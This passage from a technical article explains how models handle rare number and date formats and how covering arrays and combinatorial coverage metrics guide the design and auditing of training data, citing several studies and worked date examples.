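| Thin-space groups, decimal point | 922 436.38 | 8.3% | 0.37 |
| Period groups, decimal comma | 922.436,38 | 6.6% | 0.10 |
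| Apostrophe groups, decimal comma | 922'436,38 | 2.1% | 0.28 |

An odds ratio of 0.10 means that a model that gives ten right answers for every wrong one with numbers in the American format would give about one right answer for every wrong one when periods separate the digit groups.

The common format clearly does best, but frequency does not explain the order of the other five. The apostrophe format is the rarest but does better than three of them, while the period format is three times as common and does worst. Reddy and colleagues found that many period-separated groups of digits in the corpora are IP addresses (the numerical labels of computers on a network) or other strings that are not amounts. More scraped text would bring more of these. The period format also swaps the usual meanings of the period and the comma, so "4.359" is more than four thousand in one convention and a little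 over four in the other.

Two worked examples in the prompt raised performance by 20 to 60%, so much of the failure was not in the arithmetic. Naming the separators hardly helped. The large models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best current ones.

### Whether larger models close the gap

Larger models narrow the gap between common and rare material, but in most measurements they don't close it. Reddy and colleagues asked models to convert numbers from 20 other scripts, such as Thai and Bengali, into ordinary digits. Four large models averaged between 77% and 92% accuracy, and five small ones between 1% and 62%. But when the large models calculated directly in those scripts, their average accuracy fell by 66 to 87%.

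Most of the evidence on model size concerns facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how real, accurate and relevant the references were, from 0 to 1. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *S* is the number of published works on the topic, which stands in for its unknown frequency in the training data. In this fit, a model ten times larger helps about as much as 1,600 times as many works on the topic. The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They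 estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. This is a rough extrapolation, because the formula explains only 60% of the variation and the study is observational.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that the largest models have usually stored rare facts but often fail to recall them. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Reasoning first cut this gap from 21 points to 12.5. This helps a chatbot somewhat, but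 is less useful for a speech system that has to answer callers immediately.

Rare facts are probably harder for a model to learn than rare formats. Someone who has learned to read a few hundred prices can read a new one, but nobody can work out a town's founding date from the founding dates of other towns. Rarity accordingly does less harm on rule-like tasks. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models still prefer the grammatical version of a sentence when its words are rare, and most lost only a few points of accuracy. Larger models did not consistently do better there either, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had the smallest drop and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 the largest. Unit abbreviations fall between facts and rules, because a model that knows "mm" and "kg" still has to learn separately that "mA" means milliamperes.

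More text can also help a model learn a rare item without adding examples of it. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models of the same size trained on 10 million and 100 million words. When a word appeared equally often in both corpora, models trained on the larger one learned it better on average, presumably because they understood the surrounding language better.

The best models may already need no more data for formats that follow a regular pattern. In *PRIMETIME* (2025), frontier models read dates as odd as "7 PM 34:23 Tue March|thirty-one|2026" with near-perfect accuracy. Small models did too after fine-tuning on synthetic examples.

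## Listing formats and choosing combinations with covering arrays

Small models learned to read the unusually formatted dates in *PRIMETIME* from synthetic examples, but someone first had to decide which formats to include. The possible combinations of format choices soon become too many to write out. Software testers have the same problem with program settings, so they list the options for each setting separately, then compute a short set of cases that combines them.

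### Turning dates into factors and values

In software testing, a factor is a property that can vary, and a value is one of its settings. The factors are often separate inputs, such as the fields of a form. A date is a single string, so its factors have to be properties of the string. *DOs and DON'Ts of testing* (2016), a page of advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such properties "abstract parameters". Its example is a text search, where the properties include the length of the search string and whether it contains spaces or quotation marks.

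A designer might describe dates with ten factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Order | month first, day first, year first |
| Separator | slash, hyphen, dot, space, none |
| Digit script | Western, Devanagari, Thai |
| Month | number, abbreviation, full name |
| Year | four digits, two digits |
| Leading zeros | yes, no |
| Ordinal ending ("4th") | yes, no |
| Weekday | present, absent |
| Clock time attached | yes, no |
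| Sentence context | appointment, invoice, date of birth, list of events |

These allow 17,280 full combinations. The day and the year have too many values to list, so the designer must group them. NIST advises choosing values at the boundaries between groups and keeping most factors to about four to six values. For the day, a useful boundary is between 12 and 13, because a day above 12 cannot be a month. For the year, the English wording changes around 2000 and again around 2010 ("two thousand nine", "twenty ten"). Testing one value from each group assumes that the system handles the whole group alike. This assumption is fairly safe for a program with one rule per group but less safe for a neural network.

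Some combinations cannot occur. For example, a date without separators needs leading zeros, because "2026111" could mean 11 January or 1 November. Testers write such a rule as a constraint. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) define the complete input model as a set of factors, a set of values for each factor, and a set of constraints. In their example, the choices of operating system, browser, network and database give 36 combinations. One constraint removes two of them, and nine test cases cover every valid pair of values.

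Constraints can also imply further constraints that nobody wrote down. Suppose dates without separators need leading zeros, and a company's software prints leading zeros only with a four-digit year. Dates without separators must then have four-digit years too. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, derive all such consequences before building cases, since a program that misses one will try to cover a pair that cannot exist.

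A designer should hesitate to exclude combinations that are merely unlikely, because a wrong exclusion leaves a gap in the data, whereas keeping an unnecessary combination wastes only a sentence or two.

### Nine cases for 81 dates

Four of the factors, with three values each, are enough to show the method. They have 3⁴ = 81 full combinations. There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has nine pairs of values, which makes 54 pairs. A single case contains six pairs, so no set smaller than nine could cover them all. These nine do:

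| Case | Order | Separator | Digits | Context | 4 March 2026 as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month first | slash | Western | appointment | 03/04/2026 |
| 2 | month first | hyphen | Devanagari | invoice | ०३-०४-२०२६ |
| 3 | month first | dot | Thai | date of birth | ๐๓.๐๔.๒๐๒๖ |
| 4 | day first | slash | Devanagari | date of birth | ०४/०३/२०२६ |
| 5 | day first | hyphen | Thai | appointment | ๐๔-๐๓-๒๐๒๖ |
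| 6 | day first | dot | Western | invoice | 04.03.2026 |
| 7 | year first | slash | Thai | invoice | ๒๐๒๖/๐๓/๐๔ |
| 8 | year first | hyphen | Western | date of birth | 2026-03-04 |
| 9 | year first | dot | Devanagari | appointment | २०२६.०३.०४ |

In any two of the four factor columns, all nine pairs of values appear, each exactly once.

The nine cases cover only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations. There are four ways to choose three factors, with 27 combinations for each, and each case contains four combinations. One of the 72 missing combinations is a day-first date with slashes and Western digits, the ordinary British way of writing a date. A designer who wants both this and the American form cannot get them by rearranging the nine cases, because both forms need slashes with Western digits, and nine cases that cover every pair can include that pair only once.

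A designer should add the common formats by hand and use the array to generate the rare ones. *In-Parameter-Order* (Lei, 2005) describes PairTest, a tool that can start from an existing set of cases and add only what is missing. Covering all 108 three-way combinations takes 27 cases.

Constraints can make the set larger, even though they leave fewer combinations to cover. Suppose a rule forbids dots with Devanagari digits. Case 9 is then invalid, but deleting it also removes five valid pairs that appear nowhere else, such as year first with Devanagari digits. Covering these pairs takes two new cases, for a total of ten. Nine cases can't be enough, because Devanagari digits would have to appear three times, once with each date order, but could appear only once with slashes and once with hyphens.

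Mathematicians know the smallest number of cases that covers every pair of values when each factor has two values. Serra and colleagues note that the problem becomes NP-hard when some pairs are forbidden, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the smallest set.

### Covering arrays and their size

The nine cases form a covering array. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) gives the standard definition of a covering array CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*) as a table with *N* rows and *k* columns, filled with symbols from a set of *v*. For any *t* columns, each of the *v*ᵗ possible sequences of *t* symbols must appear in at least one row. Rows are cases, columns are factors and symbols are values, and testers call *t* the strength. The date table is a CA(9; 2, 4, 3). When there are constraints, every row must be valid, and the rows need to cover only the valid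 combinations.

A set of *t* factors has *v*ᵗ combinations of values, and each row can contain only one of them, so an array of strength *t* needs at least *v*ᵗ rows. The number of factors matters much less, as a simple argument shows. A row filled in at random contains any given *t*-way combination with probability 1/*v*ᵗ, so *N* random rows all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*v*ᵗ)ᴺ. Multiplying by the number of combinations gives the expected number missed:

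C(*k*, *t*) · *v*ᵗ · (1 − 1/*v*ᵗ)ᴺ

Here C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *k*. Once the expected number of uncovered combinations falls below 1, some array with *N* rows must cover every combination. For pairs of three-valued factors, that happens at 34 rows with four factors and at 76 rows with forty. The bound is loose, since the true minimum for four factors is nine rows, but for fixed *t* and *v* the smallest array does grow only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

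| Factors and values | All combinations | Cases covering every pair | Cases covering every three-way combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 factors, 3 values | 81 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 factors, 2 values | 1,024 | 6 | 13 |
| 20 factors, 10 values | 10²⁰ | 180 | at least 1,000 |

Testers have built the arrays of 13 and 180 cases, but smaller ones may exist. When factors have different numbers of values, the array needs at least as many rows as the product of the *t* largest numbers. Before constraints, the ten date factors above would need at least 20 of the 17,280 possible cases to cover pairs and at least 60 to cover three-way combinations. Adding an eleventh factor with two values would hardly change these minimums, whereas adding five more separators would at least double them.

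Random selection covers most combinations quickly and the last few very slowly. In an example from the NIST tutorial *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), 151 cases cover all three-way combinations of ten factors with four values each, while purely random selection would need more than 900.

### Building an array one factor at a time

Lei, Kacker and colleagues (2007), in *IPOG*, describe the method behind ACTS, a free tool from NIST that generates covering arrays. It starts with a few factors, covers their combinations completely, and then adds the other factors one by one. For pairs of the four date factors, it works like this:

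1. Write out all nine combinations of order and separator.
2. Go down the list and give each case a digit script, choosing the one that adds the most new pairs. If two scripts tie, take the one listed first. The first four cases get Western, Devanagari, Thai and Devanagari digits.
3. Check which pairs involving digit scripts are still missing, and add new cases for them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for sentence context.

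Lei and colleagues call step 2 horizontal growth and step 3 vertical growth. A new case may have cells that don't matter for the pair it was added to cover. The method leaves these blank and fills them later if they can help cover something else.

The fifth case, day first with hyphens, shows the weakness of choosing greedily. Western and Thai digits would each add two new pairs there. If the tie goes to Thai, the remaining cases cover every remaining pair and the method ends with the nine-case table above. If it goes to Western, which is first on the list, the pairs of day first with Thai digits and hyphens with Thai digits are still uncovered at the end of the column. One extra case covers both, so the final array has ten cases.

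AETG, an older commercial tool, builds one complete case at a time. For each case, it shuffles the factors and fills them in greedily about 50 times, then keeps the candidate that covers the most new pairs. Its results vary from run to run, while the method in ACTS always gives the same array for the same input. Neither guarantees the smallest array, but for seeded data an extra case only means writing another sentence.

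### How many factors a failure involves

Covering pairs or triples is enough only if failures depend on two or three factors at a time. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system that manages scientific data, and counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. They compared the result with earlier counts for recalled medical devices and for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 tutorial adds network security software and a collision-avoidance program for aircraft, whose errors researchers had planted. This table gives the cumulative share of failures:

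| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | not reported |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
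| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 meters and its flow was below 2.2 liters per minute. A set of cases covering every pair of settings would have caught this. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a device that failed only when four conditions were met: a dose given on demand, 31 days elapsed, an unchanged pump time and a charged battery. Cases chosen to cover pairs would probably have missed it. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page, updated in 2025, reports that no failure involving more than six factors has turned up since these studies.

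Some of the counts are uncertain. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and the failures that were hardest to describe may well have been the complicated ones, so the medical data may understate how many conditions a failure needs. The browser and server data may overstate it, because Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say that unclear reports led to conservative assumptions. They also warn that the approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events.

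Later evidence supports choosing test cases by the value combinations they cover. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of test cases for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues reported that, in ten commercial projects, testers using pairwise cases found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as testers who chose their cases by hand, and 13% more defects overall. Justin Hunter, who co-wrote that article, had founded a company that sells a tool for pairwise testing.

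All of this concerns hand-written programs, and the tutorial's explanation for the pattern depends on that. Programs fail at branches, and most branches test very few variables. Of 7,685 branch conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 94% involved at most two. A neural network has no such branches and computes its output from all the characters of the input together, so a misreading could depend on more factors than a typical software fault does.

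Most of the misreadings in earlier sections seem to depend on only one or two features of the input. "2 mA" fails because of one unusual unit, and "April 12, 908" because a three-digit year follows a month and day. But some of these examples were presumably published because they are easy to explain, so they are weak evidence about misreadings in general. A developer can check whether covering pairs is enough by testing a model on the 9 pairwise date cases and then on the 27 three-way cases. It is not enough if the model fails on three-way combinations whose pairs it handled correctly elsewhere. Each case needs several different sentences, and a model in training also needs more than one example of each combination.

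### Factors that nobody listed

An array covers only combinations of the listed factors. The nine date cases cover every pair, but none of them has a two-digit year, a day above 12 or a month written as a word. The Thai examples have a less obvious gap. Dates in Thailand usually count years in the Buddhist era, in which 2026 is 2569, but the four factors don't include the calendar. A larger array of the same factors would still omit it.

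*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) shows how much one factor can matter. The researchers trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 99% on upright images to 17% at 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, the density of the ink, and the image's position on a map that another network had learned from upright digits. As rotation increased and accuracy fell, the share of value pairs in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose from 0 to 28%. Without the map, this share had no correlation with error, because turning an image changes neither the digit nor its loops and hardly changes the density.

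No procedure finds every factor, but several approaches help. NIST recommends working from the specification rather than from typical uses. Another approach, mentioned in an interview in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, is category partitioning. The tester divides each input into characteristics and each characteristic into a few choices. For written language, much of this work already exists. Van Esch and Sproat's taxonomy includes classes that a designer might forget, and the grammars of a rule-based normalizer list many ways of writing each class. But the taxonomy and grammars contain only what linguists have already noticed.

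Developers can find unexpected factors in error logs. The tutorial by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describes how to narrow down the cause of a failure by looking for combinations that appear in failing cases but in no passing case. If cases 3, 5 and 7 in the date table fail and the others pass, Thai digits are the likely cause. If only case 5 fails, any of its six pairs could be responsible, and the developer has to change one factor at a time to find out which. If the model consistently reads case 8 correctly for 4 March and wrongly for 14 March over several runs, none of the listed factors can explain the difference, so one is probably missing.

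User reports come from real inputs, but people report only the errors they notice. Searching the input logs doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. A developer can replace every digit with 9 and every letter with A, so that "2026-03-04" becomes "9999-99-99", and count how often each pattern occurs. Any frequent pattern that the listed factors cannot produce points to a missing factor or value. This method easily finds new separators and lengths, but it misses Buddhist years, since 2569 and 2026 both become 9999.

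Random variation offers some protection against unknown factors. The designer can write several sentences for each of the nine cases, varying the day, year, sentence length and neighboring words, instead of using 4 March 2026 in all of them. Some of these sentences will probably contain a day above 12, or something else that matters but that nobody thought to list.

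## Measuring which formats a training set covers

A designer can also use the factors and values listed for generating cases as a checklist for existing data. The designer records which values each training example has, counts the combinations that appear, and compares them with the full list or with what users send.

### Coverage and set difference

Combinatorial coverage is the number of distinct t-way combinations in a data set, divided by the number of valid ones. For a data set *D*, the formula is

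coverage(*D*) = |*D*ᵗ| / |*U*ᵗ|

where *D*ᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in *D*, *U*ᵗ is the set of all valid ones, and the bars mean the number of items in a set. A combination that appears a thousand times counts once.

Set-difference coverage, which Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, compares two data sets. If *T* is a sample of inputs from use and *S* is the training set, it is the share of the combinations in *T* that are missing from *S*:

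set difference(*T*, *S*) = |*T*ᵗ \ *S*ᵗ| / |*T*ᵗ|

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second".

Suppose a designer at a speech company with a customer in Thailand describes dates by the four factors in the nine-case table (order, separator, digit script and sentence context), which have 54 valid pairs. The training set has all 36 pairs that involve neither Thai nor Devanagari digits. It also has two dates in Devanagari digits, both day first with hyphens, one on an invoice and one in an appointment, which add four pairs. The customer's callers use Western and Thai digits with every order, separator and context, but never use Devanagari digits.

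| | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Valid | 54 |
| In the training set | 40 |
| In the callers' input | 45 |
| In both | 36 |
| In the input but not in training | 9 |
| In training but not in the input | 4 |
| In neither | 5 |

Coverage is 40/54, or 74%, and the set difference is 9/45, or 20%.

The designer can calculate coverage before the system has any users, because it depends only on the training set and the designer's own list. For the same reason, the five pairs that nobody uses count as much as the nine that callers send every day. Adding a fourth digit script to the list would add nine valid pairs and lower coverage to 63%, even with the same data and callers.

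The set difference applies to this customer. The nine pairs behind it, which all involve Thai digits, are the ones to write examples for first. Once the training set contains them, the set difference is zero, while coverage is only 91%. The 20% set difference doesn't measure the error rate or the share of dates affected, since Thai digits could appear in one date out of a hundred or in most of them. It also depends on how much input the designer has collected, because a longer log will contain more rare pairs. The factors can also be hard to read from a log. A program can identify the separator and the script from the characters, but it can't tell from "03/04/2026" whether the day comes first.

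Swapping the two data sets gives a different number, the share of training pairs that never appear in the callers' input. Here it is 4 of 40, or 10%. Several of the experiments below depend on this share, though it has no obvious use for a designer who wants to fill gaps.

An overall percentage can also hide where the gaps are. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) recommends looking at each pair of factors separately and paying particular attention to the lowest figure. In the example, the three pairs of factors that leave out digit script are fully covered. Order with script and separator with script each have 4 of their 9 combinations, and context with script has 5, so every gap involves digit script. Coverage also drops quickly for combinations of more factors. The paper cites an analysis of tests that engineers at the train maker Bombardier wrote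 by hand. On average, the tests covered 78.6% of two-way combinations, 57% of three-way ones and 40.2% of four-way ones.

### Why presence is not enough

Two Devanagari dates were enough to count four pairs as covered, but a model learns from repetition, and one or two examples may have almost no effect. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) listed this as a weakness of the measure in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, an early presentation on using coverage for machine learning. Counting a pair after one appearance would be reasonable for software tests, because many software faults are deterministic and a faulty combination has to appear only once for someone to find it.

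Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore developed ways to measure frequency coverage, which records how often each combination appears. They used it to study skew, where some combinations are far more common than others. In a pilot study on one open-source data set, they trained several classical machine-learning algorithms and looked at how skew in the training data affected performance. They made three observations:

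- Performance may go up or down as the data becomes more skewed.
- Methods that rank features by their importance to the model don't predict which skews will matter.
- Adding more data may not undo the effects of skew.

A skewed training set probably helps when users' inputs are skewed in the same way. A model trained mostly on American dates will do well for American callers, and making all formats equally common in training could make it somewhat less accurate on the usual ones.

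The last observation matters most to a developer who plans to scrape more data. If 10,000 dates include two in Devanagari digits, 100,000 dates from the same sources will include about twenty. Coverage may go up, but Devanagari dates will still make up only one in 5,000. More data sometimes helps, as it did with all-digit dates in Sproat and Jaitly's experiment. The pilot study suggests only that developers can't count on that. It used one data set and no large neural networks, so it can't show how often more data fails to help.

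### Finding the most general gaps

Four date factors produce a short list of missing pairs. The ten factors in the longer date example have 348 pairs and 2,530 three-way combinations before constraints, so a full list of what is missing would be hard to read, and much of it would be repetitive. For example, all nine Thai pairs above are missing because the training set has no Thai digits.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2019) describes a way to find combinations of factors that have too few examples. A pattern fixes the values of some factors and leaves the others open. For example, "Thai digits" fixes one value, and "Thai digits with slashes" fixes two. A pattern is uncovered if fewer examples match it than a threshold set by the designer. Fixing another value can't increase the number of matches, so every pattern that is more specific than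 an uncovered one is also uncovered. The useful patterns to report are therefore the most general uncovered ones, which would have enough examples if any one of their fixed values were left open.

Checking every pattern takes too long when there are many factors. The fastest of the methods that Asudeh and colleagues developed, called DeepDiver, searches like this:

1. Start with nothing fixed, so that every example matches. Fix one value at a time until too few examples match.
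2. Drop fixed values one at a time for as long as the pattern stays uncovered. When dropping any of them would bring in enough examples, record the pattern.
3. Skip every pattern that is more specific or more general than the recorded one, since none of them can be a most general gap. Continue until no patterns are left.

Suppose the threshold for the date example is one. The search might fix day-first order, then slashes, then Thai digits, and find no matches. It then drops day-first order, then slashes, and still finds none. Dropping Thai digits too would match every date in the set, so the search records "Thai digits". This one entry replaces 63 more specific patterns, including all nine missing Thai pairs. Each of the five missing Devanagari pairs needs its own entry, because the set contains two Devanagari dates. With a threshold of 30, two dates would not be enough, and the search would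 report "Devanagari digits" as a single gap.

Asudeh and colleagues take their threshold of 30 from a rule of thumb in statistics, and cite similar advice from survey research to include 20 to 50 people from each minor subgroup. With a threshold of 50, they found several thousand most general gaps in a sample of 1,000 AirBnB listings with 13 attributes. Only one of these gaps had a single fixed value and fewer than forty had two, so a designer could start with those. Someone who knows the subject still has to remove combinations that make no sense.

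The next step is to choose as few new examples as possible to fill the gaps. One example can fill several gaps at once. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method, repeatedly picking the valid combination that fills the most remaining gaps until none are left. In the date example, three Thai dates that differ in order, separator and context supply all nine Thai pairs. Two Devanagari dates supply the other five pairs, for instance a month-first date of birth with slashes and a year-first date with dots. These five cases cover all 14 missing pairs. Writing 30 different sentences for each case, or 150 in all, would give every one of those pairs at least 30 examples.

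To test whether such gaps cause errors, Asudeh and colleagues used records of 6,889 people from COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants published by the news organization ProPublica. They trained a decision tree to predict whether someone had reoffended from their sex, age, race and marital status. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the data as a test and trained the model with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the rest. With none, its accuracy on the 20 women was below 50%. Accuracy rose as they added more women, with smaller gains after about 40. The model's overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so measuring only that would have missed both the problem and the improvement. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because each of the 20 women in the test accounts for five percentage points.

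The harm also depended on which group was missing. When the researchers removed men in the "other races" category from the training set, the model still got 59% of them right, but when they removed women in that category, it got only 39% right. They attribute the difference to how closely each group resembled the rest of the data. Written formats probably behave similarly. A model trained on dates with slashes and hyphens may handle dotted dates, but a script it has never seen has much less in common with its training data.

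### Whether coverage predicts errors

In the COMPAS test, the researchers created the gap themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether a designer can tell in advance if a gap measured in existing data will cause errors.

Lanus and colleagues (2021) used transfer between places as their example. The task was to decide whether each of 32,000 small satellite images from California showed a plane. Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *ATTL*, described each of these images by twelve factors, the mean and variance of its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They divided each factor into three ranges and paired each range with the labels "plane" and "no plane", which makes 72 pairs.

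| | Southern California | Northern California |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Pairs missing from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The southern set had twice as many images but covered fewer pairs. A model trained on it got 98% of southern images right but only 92% of northern ones, while a model trained on the northern images had no such drop in the south. Cody and colleagues listed the eight northern pairs missing from the south. All eight involved planes, four in dark images and four in images whose color or brightness varied a great deal. A designer could have guessed from this list what kind of images to collect. But this is a single comparison between two data sets, so it doesn't show that the set difference would be as useful for others.

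Cody and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly in 2022 with their upright and rotated handwritten digits. The share of training pairs missing from the test images, which is the swapped version of the set difference, rose as accuracy fell. The share of test pairs missing from training, which is the version that would help a designer, stayed between 5% and 10% and had no consistent relation to accuracy. The researchers also split the test images into those whose pairs had all appeared in training and those with at least one new pair.

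| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Test pairs missing from training | Accuracy, all pairs seen in training | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the model did worse on images with a new pair, so coverage identifies risky inputs, but it misses most of the errors. At 30 degrees, only 375 of the 10,000 images had a new pair. Those images account for about 180 errors, compared with about 2,300 for the rest. Filling every missing pair would have left more than 90% of the errors in place, because the factors describe rotation poorly.

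Cody and colleagues present these results as a rebuttal of a 2019 critique, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. The critique mainly targeted coverage of the neurons inside a network, and reported no correlation between that coverage and errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues measure coverage of the data instead, so their results show that data coverage can be related to errors but don't settle whether neuron coverage is.

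In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) repeated the exercise on six small public data sets about wine, rice, yeast, cars, breast cancer and a balance scale. They trained three kinds of classifier on each, split the test items into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. The two shares differed in nearly every case, which they take as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors. The size of the difference varied more with the data set than with the classifier or the number of factors in a combination.

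Group size probably explains part of this result. A small group of items contains fewer combinations than a large one, so more of the training combinations will be missing from it, whatever its items are like. An accurate classifier makes few errors, so its group of wrong answers is small and the difference is large. Cody and Freeman did find that the difference grew with accuracy. It nearly vanished only for a decision tree on the yeast data, which got 48% of the items right, so its two groups were almost the same size.

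Coverage also matters more for some factors than for others. In May 2024, Lanus, Lee and Freeman presented tests on RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft. They tested whether leaving some values of a factor out of training changed how well a model found planes in images with those values. They found strong evidence of an effect for the type of landscape and the hour of day, weaker evidence for image resolution, and none for camera angle. The result for season fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. So a low coverage figure may be harmless if the missing combinations involve factors the model hardly uses. A developer working with dates could run the same kind of test on separators and digit scripts before collecting examples of every missing pair.

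### Choosing new examples by coverage or at random

If coverage identifies useful gaps, adding examples that fill them should improve a model more than adding the same number of random examples. Ahamed and colleagues tested this on the plane images. For combinations of three, four and five factors, they took every northern image containing a combination missing from the southern set, added those images to the southern training data, and retrained. For comparison, they added the same number of northern images at random. Each accuracy in the table is the average of three training runs.

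| Northern images added | Chosen by coverage | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| 150 | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 240 | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| 395 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 758 | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| 879 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

Images chosen by coverage did better than random ones every time, but random images still provided much of the improvement, about four fifths of it with 879 images. Cody and colleagues had reported a similar gap in their earlier presentation, where 157 images chosen by coverage raised accuracy to 97% and 157 random ones raised it to 95%.

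The comparison also favors coverage because the researchers removed the chosen images from the northern set and tested on the rest. If coverage selects unusually hard images, removing them makes the remaining test easier. With 879 images, this effect alone would produce the whole gap if models misread the selected images about 11 percentage points more often than the others. That is quite possible, since the digit experiment found differences of 12 to 31 points between images with and without new pairs. With 395 images, models would have to misread the selected images about 43 points more often, so some of the advantage there is probably real. Testing both models on the same images would have avoided this problem.

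In the handwritten-digit study, Cody and colleagues found that choosing images by coverage could make results worse. They took the network trained on upright digits and continued its training with digits rotated by 60, 75 or 90 degrees. When all the new images were ones with missing pairs, accuracy didn't improve. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. A looser rule helped. The researchers found the regions of the learned map that contained images with missing pairs, and added other images from those regions to the random sample. Accuracy then started higher and seemed to rise faster. They suggest that a few isolated odd examples distort what the network has learned, while examples from the surrounding region give it connected material to learn from. This is a reason for designers of seeded data to write varied sentences around each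 gap and mix them with ordinary ones.

Ahamed, Islam and Shetty (2024), in *Targeted Transfer Learning*, used optimal transport instead of coverage to measure how far one set of data would have to move to match another. They replaced 3,000 of the 30,000 handwritten digits in the training set with images of clothing. Accuracy on clothing rose from 71.6% to 78.3% when the images came from the three types of clothing farthest from the digits, and to 74.6% when they came from the three nearest. They call the second group a random selection, but it came from the nearest types, so the experiment doesn't show whether the measure is better than random selection.

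*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) makes the fairest comparison with random choice, using six public tables of between 414 and 28,066 rows. Each method started with a few labeled rows and repeatedly chose 25 or 100 more to label. One method chose the rows with the most combinations missing from the labeled rows, another chose the rows about which the current model was least certain, and a third multiplied the two scores. The study used a random forest to choose rows, then also trained two other kinds of model on the same rows, giving 18 comparisons with random choice.

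| Method of choosing rows | Better than random choice |
|---|---|
| Missing combinations only | 5 of 18 |
| Model uncertainty only | 8 of 18 |
| Both multiplied | 14 of 18 |

Most of the combined method's gains were below 3%. Its advantage over the other methods was clearest when the rows were used to train a different kind of model, which matters because the same labels are often used for more than one model. This fits the other evidence that measuring coverage shows which combinations are missing, but not whether the model needs examples of them. A designer can check this by running the current model on a few test sentences for each missing combination, then write training examples only for the combinations it gets wrong.

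### Coverage in a model's own representations

All of these measures need a list of factors. Another option is to measure gaps between embeddings, the numbers a network computes from each input. Inputs that the network treats as similar have similar embeddings, so an input whose embedding is far from all the others may be of a kind that is rare in the data.

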